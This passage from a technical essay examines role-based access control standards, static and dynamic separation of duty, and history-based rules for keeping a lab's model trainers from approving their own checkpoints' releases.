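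Li and colleagues suggested using user and permission inheritance everywhere and adding activation inheritance wherever people can activate several roles at once. This keeps the separation rules effective but gives every Research Lead session access to the weights.

The standard does not make clear which kinds of inheritance it requires. ANSI leaves it to implementers whether inherited roles become active automatically. Li and colleagues inferred from the standard's functions that it adopts user and permission inheritance. However, Liu and Stoller noticed that CheckAccess considers only permissions assigned directly to active roles, not inherited ones, so Ruth would have to activate Trainer after all. The text supports their reading, since ANSI redefined several functions for hierarchies but not CheckAccess. It did redefine RolePermissions, an optional function that lists what a role may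 do. A product built exactly to the text could therefore list "read checkpoint 41" under Research Lead and still deny Ruth access when she tried to read it in that role.

Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu objected to the whole analysis in *RBAC Standard Rationale*. They replied that the standard deliberately combines user and permission inheritance, and that interpreting hierarchies differently in different circumstances would confuse practitioners. They have a point, since a reviewer must know what a hierarchy's links do to interpret it. But the 2004 text of the standard also separates the two kinds of inheritance. It describes distributed systems that manage hierarchies through users alone, and notes that permission inheritance implies nothing about who belongs to a role.

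### No role above two exclusive roles

Two roles are mutually exclusive when an organisation forbids one person to combine them, either altogether or at the same time. Kuhn, in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*, proved in 1997 that such rules limit the shape of the hierarchy. If E is the set of exclusive pairs, the theorem runs:

If (i, j) ∈ E, there is no role k such that k ≥ i and k ≥ j.

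The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that k is senior to both i and j, and that someone activates k.
2. Activating a role also activates every role below it, so i and j are now both active.
3. Exclusive roles can never be active together, so k cannot exist.

It follows that an organisation with even one pair of exclusive roles cannot have a "root" role senior to all the others. If the example lab makes Trainer and Release Approver exclusive, neither Research Lead nor Lab Head can keep its place in the hierarchy. If it makes Trainer and Deployer exclusive instead, only Lab Head loses its place, because Trainer and Deployer belong to different teams. Exclusive roles may still share a junior role, so both can inherit from a basic Employee role.

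Step 2 assumes activation inheritance. Kuhn made this a basic rule of his model and acknowledged that it made his hierarchy stricter than the one in RBAC96. ANSI does not require it. Suppose the lab's product supports only permission inheritance, and the lab forbids activating Trainer and Release Approver in the same session. Nadia could then activate Lab Head and use both roles' permissions without breaking the rule, since neither role would be active. The assumption matters less if the lab forbids anyone to belong to both roles. User inheritance is then enough for the proof, because anyone appointed Lab Head would immediately count as belonging to both.

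Sandhu and colleagues had been more permissive. They thought it might sometimes be acceptable for a supervisor to inherit the permissions of two mutually exclusive roles, and wanted the model to leave the choice open. This flexibility may suit a project where the supervisor's access does little harm. With weights, the exception would go to the person whose account already has the most access. Kuhn's stricter rule also has a practical benefit, because an administrator who tries to copy the organisation chart gets an error message and has to choose between the chart and the separation rule.

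The corollary does not affect the storage machine's own administrator account, also called root, because that account bypasses the role system.

### Removing a link

Li and colleagues showed that the standard handles changes to a role hierarchy badly. In their example, engineers temporarily served as quality-assurance staff before a product release. At the lab, suppose Research Lead is senior to both Trainer and Evaluator. Before a release, the lab wants Evaluators to repair small faults in the checkpoints they test, so Hilde places Evaluator above Trainer. Afterwards she removes the link and expects the old hierarchy back.

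Under the standard's formal definition, Research Lead no longer inherits Trainer's access after Hilde deletes the temporary link. The system rebuilds the hierarchy from the remaining direct links, meaning those with no other role in between. While the temporary link existed, Research Lead reached Trainer through Evaluator, so its original link to Trainer stopped counting as direct.

A system could instead keep the implied links when it deletes a direct one. That would preserve Ruth's access but cause trouble elsewhere. Suppose the lab also has a Senior Evaluator role above Evaluator, with no link to Trainer. The table shows how each method goes wrong, with ">" for "is senior to":

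| Stage | Dropping implied links | Keeping implied links |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Research Lead > Evaluator; Research Lead > Trainer | Senior Evaluator > Evaluator |
| With the temporary link | Research Lead > Evaluator > Trainer | Senior Evaluator > Evaluator > Trainer |
| After its removal | Research Lead > Evaluator | Senior Evaluator > Evaluator; Senior Evaluator > Trainer |

For weights, keeping too much is the worse error, because the Senior Evaluators can go on reading and writing checkpoints indefinitely.

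A buyer cannot tell from the standard whether a product will keep or drop implied links. The formal command drops them, but an annex leaves the choice to the implementer. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu contradicted the formal command in their reply, writing that the standard retains implied links.

Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu's main answer was that organisations should not use the hierarchy for temporary arrangements and could use delegation instead. This is good advice for the release, because Hilde could assign the Evaluators to Trainer for a week without changing the hierarchy. But organisations also remove links they meant to be permanent, for example when two teams split, and this causes the same errors. They also noted that vendors may add their own commands for deleting links, so each buyer has to find out what those commands do.

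Li and colleagues proposed that the system store the links an administrator has added and calculate the rest from them, so that deleting a link reverses adding it. Liu and Stoller rewrote the specification this way and found that the commands for adding and deleting links became much simpler. A lab can test its own product by listing the authorised users of every role, adding and then removing a link, and checking that the list is unchanged.

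### How access built up at one bank

Dresdner Bank, which Schaad and colleagues examined in a case study, had run its own role-based system since 1990. By 2001 the system had about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. Each role combined an official position, such as group manager, with a job function, such as financial analyst. Roles did not inherit access from one another, so administrators listed every role's access in full.

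In the case that Schaad and colleagues examined, the bank's managers already had their subordinates' access without inheritance. A financial analyst at clerk level had 16 access rights across three applications, and a group manager in the same function had all of those plus six more. With inheritance, the bank could have cut the manager's list from 22 entries to six. Schaad and colleagues did not recommend this because they did not know whether a head of division, further up, needed the same rights, and because the bank would have had to recheck its tables for conflicts between duties.

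Employees also gained access by holding more than one role. The bank intended each employee to have one role but allowed up to four, for instance to cover for a sick colleague or to split the day between two branches. The system had no sessions, so employees with several roles had the rights of all of them whenever they logged in. Employees who left the bank lost access automatically, because the system took its data from the personnel database every night. That database did not include consultants. Administrators gave consultants access to applications directly, bypassing roles, and usually kept their deactivated accounts for the next project.

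Schaad and colleagues did not follow individuals over time, so their study identifies ways access can accumulate but not how quickly. None of these ways depended on a role hierarchy, which suggests that a lab without one still has to watch for accumulation.

### Keeping leads away from the weights

RBAC96 includes a remedy called private roles. The lab would split Trainer in two by adding a role above it, Private Trainer, with the permissions to read and write checkpoints. Dana moves into this new role. Research Lead stays above the ordinary Trainer role, which keeps only the permissions the lab is willing to share, such as reading a run's progress report. No role sits above Private Trainer, so the lab can make it mutually exclusive with other private roles without conflicting with Kuhn's theorem. The lab can also set the maximum membership of the ordinary Trainer role to zero, so that everyone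 who trains models uses the private role.

Some systems get a similar effect by blocking the inheritance of selected permissions. Sandhu and colleagues preferred private roles because the hierarchy then still accurately shows who has which permissions.

Moffett and Lupu objected that private roles add so many roles and links that they cancel much of the saving inheritance was meant to bring. At the example lab they would cancel nearly all of it, because almost every permission in its table concerns the weights, their release or the access system itself. The lab would need private versions of all seven working roles and would have little to put in the shared ones.

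A lab this size would do better to keep reporting lines out of the permission hierarchy. The personnel database can record that Dana reports to Ruth. The access system needs only the links where the senior role is a specialised form of the junior one, such as Trainer above Employee. Leads then get the few other permissions they need by direct assignment. Moffett and Lupu came to a similar conclusion. They doubted that inherited access was worth the extra mechanisms and thought reporting lines were more useful for limiting who may pass authority to whom.

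The lab still needs periodic reviews because someone may add a link later. The standard has no function that lists the roles with a given permission, but Liu and Stoller proposed one, PermissionRoles. Given the permission to read checkpoint 41, it returns Trainer, and AuthorizedUsers then returns Dana, Ruth and Nadia for that role. Omar can compare this list with the result of AssignedUsers, which returns only Dana, and see that Ruth and Nadia can read the weights only through inheritance. The lab can then assign them the role directly or remove the links through which they inherit it. Omar should repeat the check after every reorganisation, because a single new link can change a whole team's access.

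## What does static separation of duty guarantee?

A person can accumulate access through inheritance, but also when an administrator assigns them two roles that no one should hold together. Static separation of duty (SSD), another optional component of the standard, lets a lab forbid such combinations in advance by limiting which roles one user may hold. But a lab usually wants to limit what people can do to a checkpoint, and limiting their roles achieves this only under certain conditions.

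### The rule in symbols

An SSD constraint is a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is a whole number between 2 and the size of the set. No user may hold n or more of the roles in rs. In the 2004 text, ANSI expresses this through the lists of users assigned to each role:

for every t ⊆ rs with |t| ≥ n: ⋂ `assigned_users(r)` = ∅, over every r in t

In other words, if Omar compares the user lists of any n roles in the set, no name appears on all of them. The example lab's rule that no Trainer may be a Release Approver becomes ({Trainer, Release Approver}, 2). Earlier models allowed only pairs like this one, and ANSI considered that too restrictive. A company might let an employee hold two of its four purchasing roles but not three, which takes a set of four roles with n = 3.

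When roles form a hierarchy, the standard replaces `assigned_users` with `authorized_users`, so that inherited membership counts too. Ruth is both Research Lead and Release Approver. If the lab puts Research Lead above Trainer, she passes the plain version of the rule but fails the hierarchical one, because she also counts as a Trainer.

A product with both components has to check the constraints whenever an administrator assigns a user to a role, adds a link to the hierarchy, or creates or tightens a constraint. It must refuse a new constraint that a user already violates, so Hilde has to resolve the conflict in Ruth's roles before she can add the constraint.

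The printed formula for assigning users treats the user as a new member of the assigned role but not of the roles below it. If Ruth is already a Release Approver and Hilde makes her a Research Lead, the formula does not count her as a Trainer, although she has become one too. The text beside the formula does require every constraint to hold after the assignment, so a vendor who implemented only the formula would get this wrong. A lab can check its product by trying the assignment on a test account.

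### A policy about permissions, a rule about roles

The standard's command that grants a permission to a role does not check SSD constraints. An administrator could let Release Approvers write to checkpoint 41, and Ruth could then alter a model and sign its release without violating any constraint.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's original 1992 definition of separation of duty was broader. Under it, no single individual may execute every transaction in a given set. Checking this required knowing who holds which roles and which transactions each role allows. In 1995, Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn defined the static form by role membership alone, and the standard kept that definition.

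In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li and colleagues argued that this confuses an objective with a mechanism for reaching it. They wrote the objective, or policy, as:

ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩

Here the p's are the permissions that a sensitive task needs, and k is the smallest number of people who should be able to complete it. The policy holds if no k − 1 users together have all the permissions. The policy is defined without roles, so an organisation that has none could adopt it. An SSD constraint is a mechanism, and whether it enforces the policy depends on which permissions each role has. Also, k is a number of people, while the n in (rs, n) is a number of roles held by one person.

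Li and colleagues saw two dangers in treating the constraint as the policy. Administrators may write constraints without stating their purpose, so nobody can tell whether they work. Or the constraints may work at first but stop working when someone changes a role's permissions.

Some separation-of-duty policies cannot be enforced by limiting which roles a person may combine. If a single role has every permission that a task needs, one person with that role can complete the task. Chen and Li (2006), in *Constraint Generation for Separation of Duty*, proved the general version for policies that require at least k people. If some k − 1 roles have all the permissions between them, k − 1 people with one role each can complete the task, and the only constraints that could stop them would leave some role that nobody can hold. To fix this, the lab has to split the roles before it writes any constraints.

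### Permissions that leak out through other roles

Kuhn had already stated the two-person case of the policy in 1997 and called it the safety condition. If C(t) is the set of permissions that task t requires, then for every user u:

C(t) ⊈ the union of the permissions of all u's roles

He used four roles to show how mutual exclusion can fail to ensure this. Roles P and Q are mutually exclusive, and Q has permissions b and c. Role R also has b, and role S also has c. A user in P cannot join Q but can join R and S, and so gets both of Q's permissions.

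The same thing could easily happen at the lab. Suppose Trainer and Release Approver are mutually exclusive, and a Release Approver can read evaluation report 41 and sign release record 41. Someone later creates a Report Reader role for staff who follow test results, and a Release Clerk role that can sign records while Ruth is on holiday. Each new role looks harmless, but the rule lets Dana, a Trainer, hold both, and she can then approve her own checkpoint.

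Kuhn distinguished two strengths of exclusion by how far roles may share permissions:

- **Complete exclusion:** a permission that belongs to an exclusive role belongs to no other role in the system.
- **Partial exclusion:** exclusive roles may share permissions with each other and with outside roles, as long as each has at least one permission that the other lacks.

The lab's arrangement provides only partial exclusion, which Kuhn proved is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Complete exclusion is sufficient if the lab divides the task's permissions among exclusive roles and applies the exclusion when it assigns people to roles, not just when they activate them.

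Complete exclusion is restrictive because it covers every permission an exclusive role has. Only Trainers could read checkpoint 41, so an engineer who investigates crashed training runs would need the whole Trainer role, including permission to write. Kuhn suggested giving each sensitive permission its own role, which other roles can inherit. Anyone who inherits that role counts as an authorised user of it, so the constraint still applies to them.

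A lab can also manage without complete exclusion. It can stop anyone from both writing a checkpoint and signing its release by giving each of those two permissions to exactly one role and making the two roles exclusive. It can then give as many roles as it likes permission to read the evaluation report. The mistake in the example above was letting Release Clerks sign.

Chen and Li used an example with five roles and four permissions to show other ways constraints can go wrong. Role r₁ has permission p₁, r₂ has p₂, r₃ has both p₃ and p₄, and r₅ has p₄. Role r₄ has p₃ and inherits p₁ and p₂ because it is senior to r₁ and r₂. The policy is that no single person may have all four permissions.

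| Constraints | Enforces the policy? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ({r₁, r₂, r₃}, 3) and ({r₁, r₂, r₄, r₅}, 4) | Yes | None |
| ({r₃, r₄}, 2) and ({r₁, r₂, r₅}, 3) | No | One person can hold r₁, r₂ and r₃ |
| ({r₁, r₃}, 2) and ({r₂, r₅}, 2) | Yes | Forbids holding r₁, r₃ and r₅, which is safe because p₂ is missing |
| ({r₁, r₂}, 2) | Yes | Nobody can hold r₄ |

The second row fails even though it mentions all five roles. The last row is a case of Kuhn's theorem that no usable role can be senior to two mutually exclusive roles. Chen and Li extended the theorem to larger sets, showing that a constraint (rs, n) makes some role unusable exactly when n of the roles in rs share a senior role. A program can check this condition quickly.

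### A release that needs three people

Suppose the lab requires at least three people to release a model. A release needs four permissions, each assigned to only one role: writing the checkpoint (Trainer), writing the evaluation report (Evaluator), signing the release record (Release Approver) and deploying the checkpoint (Deployer).

The policy is that no two people together may have all four permissions. Hilde first tries to limit everyone to two of the four roles, with the constraint ({Trainer, Evaluator, Release Approver, Deployer}, 3). This doesn't enforce the policy, because Dana can be Trainer and Evaluator while Ruth is Release Approver and Deployer, and the two of them can release a model without anyone else.

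Her second idea is ({Trainer, Evaluator, Release Approver}, 2). It works because it makes these roles mutually exclusive, so three different people must fill them. The Deployer may be one of those people or someone else.

Li and colleagues gave a general formula that explains both results. If each person may hold at most j − 1 roles from a set, then k − 1 people can cover at most (k − 1)(j − 1) of them. The set therefore needs one more role than that to force in another person:

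size of the set = (k − 1)(j − 1) + 1

To require at least three people when each can hold only one role from the set (j = 2), the set must contain three roles, as in Hilde's second constraint. If each person can hold up to two (j = 3), the set must contain five. Hilde's first constraint had only four. It would have required three people if the release had also needed a permission that only the Storage Operator has and she had added that role to the set.

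The second constraint is stricter than the policy. Dana, Ruth and Paulo are the lab's only Trainer, Release Approver and Deployer, so any release already needs all three and the lab meets its policy. The constraint would still force Dana to give up either Trainer or Evaluator. Hilde could make a different three of the four roles exclusive, but each choice rules out some other safe arrangement.

No set of SSD constraints can allow every safe arrangement and forbid every unsafe one. In one safe arrangement, Dana is Trainer and Evaluator, and two other people each hold one of the remaining roles. In another, Ruth is Release Approver and Deployer, and two other people each hold one of the remaining roles. Constraints that allowed every safe arrangement would have to allow both Dana's pair of roles and Ruth's. But SSD constraints apply to each person separately, so they would also have to allow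 both pairs at once, which would let Dana and Ruth release a model without anyone else.

Li and colleagues proved that, if each role supplies one needed permission, the same problem arises whenever a task needs more than two people but fewer people than there are roles. An exact constraint exists in the other two cases. If the task needs two people, the lab forbids anyone from holding all the roles. If it needs as many people as there are roles, the lab forbids anyone from holding more than one.

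### How hard it is to check

Li and colleagues also worked out how much computation each kind of check needs:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do the current role assignments obey the SSD constraints? | Easy |
| Does the current access obey the policy? | coNP-complete |
| Do the constraints enforce the policy, whatever roles people get in future? | coNP-complete |

Checking the constraints is easy because a program can take one person at a time and count their roles in each set. When Hilde assigns someone a new role, the program has to recheck only that person.

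In a coNP-complete problem, a "no" answer has a short proof, but a "yes" answer may not. If the lab's policy fails, Omar can prove it by naming two people who have all four permissions between them. To prove that it holds, he has to rule out every pair. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves a coNP-complete problem in time that always stays within a fixed power of the input size, and such an algorithm for one of these problems would yield one for all of them.

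The third question is hard even in its simplest form, where roles are exclusive in pairs and the policy is that no one person may have every permission. Li and colleagues called this "quite surprising" because researchers had relied on exclusive roles for years without asking whether anyone could verify that they worked.

There is a practical way to attack the third question. Li and colleagues translated it into a logic puzzle of a kind called SAT, for which programmers have built solvers that handle most instances quickly. For a two-person policy, each role becomes a statement that is true if some imaginary employee holds it. Dana's route through the Report Reader and Release Clerk roles gives four conditions:

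- to write the checkpoint: Trainer
- to read the report: Release Approver or Report Reader
- to sign the record: Release Approver or Release Clerk
- to obey the constraint: not Trainer, or not Release Approver

A solver finds that all four hold if the employee is Trainer, Report Reader and Release Clerk but not Release Approver. These roles violate the policy but satisfy the constraint, so Hilde can see from them what to fix. If the solver finds no solution, the constraint enforces the policy.

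Replacing roles with attributes, such as a person's team or clearance, will not necessarily avoid such problems. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) examines an attribute-based standard that ANSI also publishes. It proves that determining whether any sequence of permitted changes could give someone new access is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. The paper's algorithm is faster than a brute-force search, but it runs close to its worst case when there are small groups of mutually exclusive attributes, which separation of duty tends to produce.

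### What this means at a company's scale

"coNP-complete" describes the worst case as problems grow, and a lab's own problem may be small. Li and colleagues noted that the direct check gets much harder only as the required number of people rises. For a two-person policy, a program checks each user, and for a three-person policy it checks every pair. With Dresdner Bank's 40,000 users, a three-person policy would mean checking about 800 million pairs, and a four-person policy would mean checking more than ten trillion groups of three.

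In *Direct Static Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies*, Wang and Li later timed a direct check on a Pentium 4 desktop. Their test policy was more complicated than a headcount because it also specified which roles some participants must or must not have.

| Permissions needed | Users | Policy holds? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | Yes | 0.047 seconds |
| 10 | 10 | Yes | 1.0 seconds |
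| 10 | 20 | Yes | 5.8 seconds |
| 10 | 40 | Yes | 97.7 seconds |
| 10 | 40 | No | 5.7 seconds |

Doubling the number of users from 20 to 40 made the check about 17 times slower when the policy held. When the policy failed, the program could stop at the first group that broke it. Wang and Li admitted that the method did not scale very well and left open whether it was practical in real organisations.

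Those figures are less discouraging than they look for a company with thousands of employees, because Wang and Li's program excludes most employees before the search begins. It ignores anyone with none of the relevant permissions. If several people have the same relevant permissions and roles, it considers only one of them.

This shortcut greatly reduces the checking needed for a plain headcount. Four permissions can form only 15 non-empty combinations, so there are at most 15 kinds of employee under the release policy. A program has to try 15 single kinds and 105 pairs, whether the lab employs seven people or 7,000. The number of combinations rises quickly as the list of permissions grows, but a lab can keep the list for each sensitive task short.

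Wang and Li thought research should prioritise direct checks, partly because constraints often forbid safe assignments. Li and colleagues had been more favourable to constraints. They pointed out that role assignments change more often than anything else in the system, so a direct check has to run more often, and that most organisations have far fewer roles than users. They preferred to generate constraints automatically from the policy to avoid verifying them afterwards.

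For a policy as small as the lab's, the direct check seems better. It would let Dana keep both her roles, and because it starts from permissions, it would also catch the Release Clerk. But a product built to the standard enforces constraints, not policies, so the lab would have to write a short script that collects each person's permissions, using the optional function UserPermissions if the product has it. The lab would have to run it before every change to an assignment, a role's permissions or the hierarchy. It can still use SSD for pairs of roles that nobody should ever combine, so that it has some protection if someone forgets to run the script.

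### Moving someone from one role to the other

Even a perfect check of the lab's current access can miss a violation of separation of duty, because people's permissions can change while a task is under way. In Li and colleagues' example, Bob orders goods while he has permission to do so. The company then withdraws that permission and lets him authorise payments instead, and he authorises payment for his own order. He never had both permissions at once, so the static policy held throughout, but he still carried out both steps, which the policy was meant to prevent.

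At the lab, Dana writes checkpoint 41 as a Trainer and plants a fault in it. A month later she changes jobs, so Hilde removes her from Trainer and Evaluator and makes her a Release Approver. The SSD constraint allows this because Dana now holds only one of the exclusive roles. When checkpoint 41 comes up for release, she signs the record. With two more transfers, she could also write the evaluation report and deploy the model, completing all four steps alone.

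Li and colleagues suggested two remedies. One is for an organisation to clear every unfinished task that involves a permission before it withdraws that permission from anyone. That may work for purchase orders, which a company can settle or cancel within weeks. It is poorly suited to model development, because a lab may release a checkpoint, or build a new model on it, long after the person who wrote it has moved on. Discarding Dana's unreleased checkpoints whenever she changed jobs could waste months of training.

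Their other remedy is to treat unfinished tasks specially, for example by keeping a history of who performed each step. Dana could then become a Release Approver for every checkpoint except those she had worked on. To set this up, Hilde needs to get a list of those checkpoints from the access log, because the role assignments show only what Dana may do now.

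## When is dynamic separation of duty enough?

A static rule that keeps Trainers from approving releases also stops Dana from approving models she had no part in. At a lab with few senior researchers, that can rule out a qualified reviewer unnecessarily. Dynamic separation of duty (DSD) lets one person hold conflicting roles but limits which of them can be active in the same session. This is enough when the risk ends as soon as the person drops the first role. For model releases it usually isn't, because the checkpoint stays in storage after its Trainer logs out, and she could approve it in a later session.

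### The rule and the cash drawer

A DSD constraint has the same form as a static one, (rs, n), but it applies to the roles active in a session instead of the roles a person holds. In their critique of the standard, Li and colleagues condensed the official formula to one line:

for every session s: |`session_roles(s)` ∩ rs| < n

Suppose the example lab replaces its static rule with the DSD constraint ({Trainer, Release Approver}, 2), and Hilde makes Dana a Release Approver as well as a Trainer. Dana may use either role but must drop one before she activates the other. The system checks the constraint when a session starts and whenever someone adds a role to that session. A new constraint must also hold in every session already open, so Hilde cannot create this constraint while anyone has both roles active.

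The original standard, ANSI's *Information Technology* (2004), gives the example of an employee who is assigned both the Cashier and Cashier Supervisor roles. Supervisors acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. To act as a Supervisor, the employee has to close their own drawer and drop the Cashier role, so employees never supervise their own open drawers.

This example depends on the drawer as well as the constraint. The constraint doesn't cover drawers, so the employer's software has to tie the Cashier role to an open drawer. The lab has no equivalent of a drawer to close when Dana drops the Trainer role, because checkpoint 41 remains in storage with whatever she wrote to it.

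### Less power at any one time

DSD limits the damage that a person, or a program running in that person's session, can do at any moment. ANSI calls this "timely revocation of trust", meaning that permissions do not last longer than the duty that requires them.

The benefit is clearest with malware. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) describes a Trojan horse (a harmful program disguised as a useful one) that approves its author's purchase order without the approver's knowledge. At the lab, Dana might install a plotting tool that contains hidden code. If she runs it with only Trainer active, the code can damage checkpoint 41 but cannot sign a release. With both roles active, it could damage the checkpoint and sign a release within seconds, and the log would record both actions under Dana's name.

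The protection fails if the code can switch roles by itself, since the standard doesn't require users to prove their identity again. Simon and Zurko addressed this in Adage, an access control toolkit they were building. An administrator could mark a powerful role so that the user had to confirm its use through a trusted path, a channel to the security system that other programs cannot imitate. Adage could require confirmation for every action, for only the first, or for none.

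The lab might require confirmation for every release signature but not for running an evaluation. Simon and Zurko advised against requiring confirmation for every role, because people look for ways around burdensome security procedures.

### The same person in the next session

On Monday Dana trains checkpoint 41 and logs out. On Tuesday she starts a new session as Release Approver and signs the checkpoint's release. The lab wanted to prevent people from approving their own checkpoints, but Dana did so without violating the constraint because she never had both roles active in the same session.

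ANSI's description of DSD refers to roles active "within or across a user's sessions", but the formula covers each session separately. Dana can therefore train in one window and approve in another without waiting until Tuesday. A vendor could close this gap by counting a person's active roles across all open sessions, but she could still wait and approve on Tuesday.

In their paper on mutually exclusive roles, Li and colleagues argued that DSD does not seem to enforce separation of duty at all:

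1. Separation of duty requires at least two people to complete a sensitive task.
2. Each session belongs to one person.
3. A task that needs two people therefore needs at least two sessions.
4. DSD restricts the roles within a session, but not who may open the other sessions.

They concluded that the rule serves least privilege instead, noting that the standard's rationale describes it as "extended support" for that principle.

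In its rationale, ANSI also claims that some roles conflict only when a person has both active at once, and that DSD then gives an organisation more flexibility than a static rule. Li and colleagues did not accept this. The claim is true of the cash drawer, provided that the cashier cannot log in as Supervisor at another till while the drawer is open. The standard's printed formula would allow that login, so its own example needs a check across sessions. Li and colleagues are right about checkpoints, because the conflict comes from Dana's earlier work on the file and remains after she drops the role.

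Dynamic separation originally meant something stronger. When Ferraiolo and Kuhn introduced RBAC in 1992, they described a dynamic policy under which one person could both initiate and authorise payments, but never authorise a payment they had initiated. They noted that the system would have to check the user's identity as well as the role. Li and colleagues trace the narrower meaning, which the standard adopted, to a 1995 paper by Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn. A lab whose vendor offers "dynamic separation of duty" should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

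### A way around the rule through senior roles

Role hierarchies can weaken DSD even within one session. Suppose the lab adds a Training Lead role above Trainer and a Release Lead role above Release Approver, and gives Ruth both lead roles. No single role is senior to both Trainer and Release Approver, so this hierarchy does not conflict with Kuhn's theorem.

Ruth activates Training Lead and then Release Lead. Under the standard's formal definition, each activation adds only the role she names to her session, and the system checks the constraint against only the roles in the session. Neither role is in the constraint's role set. If senior roles inherit their juniors' permissions, Ruth can now write checkpoint 41 and sign its release in the same session.

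The remedy that Li and colleagues proposed is activation inheritance, which switches on the junior roles as well:

| Ruth's request | Only the named role becomes active | Junior roles become active too |
|---|---|---|
| Activate Training Lead | Allowed; no restricted role is active | Allowed; Trainer is active |
| Add Release Lead | Allowed; still no restricted role is active | Refused; Trainer and Release Approver would both be active |

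A vendor could get the same result by counting junior roles when it checks the constraint, without activating them.

In *RBAC Standard Rationale*, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that a user can activate a junior role without its senior, and they called the rest of the analysis of inheritance "moot". Their reply does not answer this point, because Ruth's route depends on activating the senior roles and works whether or not she could have activated Trainer directly.

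It is unclear whether the 2012 revision closed the loophole. The published scope of ANSI's *Information Technology* (2012) does not cover how constraints treat inherited roles. Hilde can test the lab's product in a few minutes by giving a dummy user both senior roles and trying to activate them together.

### Checking who has already acted

To stop Dana on Tuesday, the system has to know what she did on Monday. Researchers had worked out how to do this before the standard existed. In 1990, Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, described how offices process invoices. A purchasing officer with time to spare may enter invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But no officer verifies an invoice that he entered himself. Their rule lets a person carry out a transaction on an item if:

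- the person has authority for that type of transaction on the item, and
- the person has carried out no other transaction on the same item.

One proposal was to give each item a label with a space for every type of transaction. Each space starts as "not permitted" or "not yet executed". When someone completes a step, the system replaces "not yet executed" with that user's ID.

*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) uses a similar record called a transaction control expression. It lists the steps in order, with the role that may perform each one, and the system fills in names as people act. In Sandhu's example, a clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. Once Tom has prepared the voucher and Dick has approved it, the system blocks Tom from issuing the cheque but allows Harry to do so. Tom can still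 issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

For two of the lab's checkpoints, the record might look like this, if Igor has also become a Trainer:

| Step | Role required | Checkpoint 41 | Checkpoint 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Trainer | Dana | Igor |
| Evaluate | Evaluator | Igor | Dana |
| Approve | Release Approver | not yet executed | not yet executed |
| Deploy | Deployer | not yet executed | not yet executed |

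Dana trained checkpoint 41, so she may not approve it, but she may evaluate checkpoint 42. If she does, she may not approve 42 under Nash and Poland's rule or Sandhu's, because both require a different person for every step.

Simon and Zurko thought that rules of this kind could be too strict, since a second action on the same item is sometimes harmless. They defined history-based separation of duty more loosely, so that nobody may perform all the actions in a task on the same target. For the lab this would be too loose. Dana could train checkpoint 41 and approve it, as long as Igor did the evaluation. The lab has to name the steps it wants to keep apart:

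u may approve checkpoint c only if u ∉ `trained(c)`

Here `trained(c)` is the set of everyone who has written to the checkpoint, and u must also have the Release Approver role active.

Simon and Zurko's example rule for purchase orders lets a person approve an order if somebody else created it. That works when each order has one creator. But if Dana and Igor both trained checkpoint 41, a rule copied from the example would let Dana approve it, because Igor also trained it. The lab instead needs the condition that a user has never performed a given action on a target, which Adage could also express.

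### What the system has to remember

Simon and Zurko pictured the history as a three-dimensional table of people, actions and targets, with a yes or no in each cell. For the lab's seven people, four release steps and 200 checkpoints, the table has 5,600 cells. A computer can easily store that, or the table for a much larger company.

Making sure that each entry identifies the right person is harder. If Dana has two accounts, the system must treat them as one person, or she can train with the first and approve with the second. Adage let administrators link a person's accounts, but Simon and Zurko acknowledged that the system had no way to check whether administrators had found every account. If the cluster saves checkpoints under a shared service account, the record will show that account unless the software also records who started the run.

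The history also has to accommodate staff absences. Sometimes the only authorised person available for the next step has already done an earlier one. Nash and Poland warned that staff would then borrow passwords. They suggested letting a second person rerun the earlier step and replace the first person's ID with their own. Sandhu would have let the second person take over responsibility without redoing the work.

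A lab can use the first method for evaluations, because Igor can rerun Dana's tests and get his own results. Neither method is safe for training. Dana's changes stay in the weights even if Igor replaces her name with his, and he cannot find a hidden fault by reading billions of numbers. Retraining the model from scratch would be safe but could take months.

When someone alters an item after others have checked it, Nash and Poland would reset the affected steps to "not yet executed". The lab needs the same rule, so that if Dana writes to checkpoint 41 after Ruth has approved it, Ruth's approval lapses.

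The 2004 standard has no functions for keeping such a history, so a lab has to build them or buy a product that includes them. A draft specification, OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Separation of Duties Version 1.0* (2022), describes how to write separation rules in XACML, an access policy language, without tying the duties to roles.

### When is it the same checkpoint?

An invoice keeps its identity until somebody pays it. Checkpoints are harder to follow, because researchers copy them, train them further and combine them.

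Exact copies are the easiest case. If the history is in a label attached to the file, copying the weights into a new file may produce a blank label. The lab can instead index its records by a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents. Every exact copy has the same hash and so the same history. But changing a single weight, or saving the file in another format, produces a different hash.

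Suppose Igor fine-tunes checkpoint 41, and the result becomes checkpoint 57. Judged by its fingerprint, 57 is a new item with Igor as its only trainer, so Dana may approve it. Yet most of what the model can do still comes from her training run, and a fault she planted may have survived the fine-tuning. The rule therefore has to follow the model's ancestry:

`all_trainers(c)` = `trained(c)` ∪ `all_trainers(p)`, for every parent p of c

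A merged checkpoint combines the weights of two or more models, and everyone who trained any of those models counts as having trained it. However, a checkpoint should not inherit its parents' approvals. Ruth's approval of checkpoint 41 does not cover Igor's changes in checkpoint 57, so 57 needs its own evaluation and approval.

Access rules can already express ancestry. *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* (Crampton and Sellwood, 2018) describes a model that decides requests by following chains of relationships, such as from a doctor to a patient to that patient's records. A chain can repeat a link any number of times. The lab could therefore bar anyone who trained a checkpoint's ancestor from approving that checkpoint, using a chain of "trained" followed by one or more "parent of" links. A second rule would bar anyone who trained the checkpoint itself. These rules work only if the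 parent links are complete, so the training software should record them automatically from the checkpoints each run reads. A Trainer who enters them by hand could leave one out.

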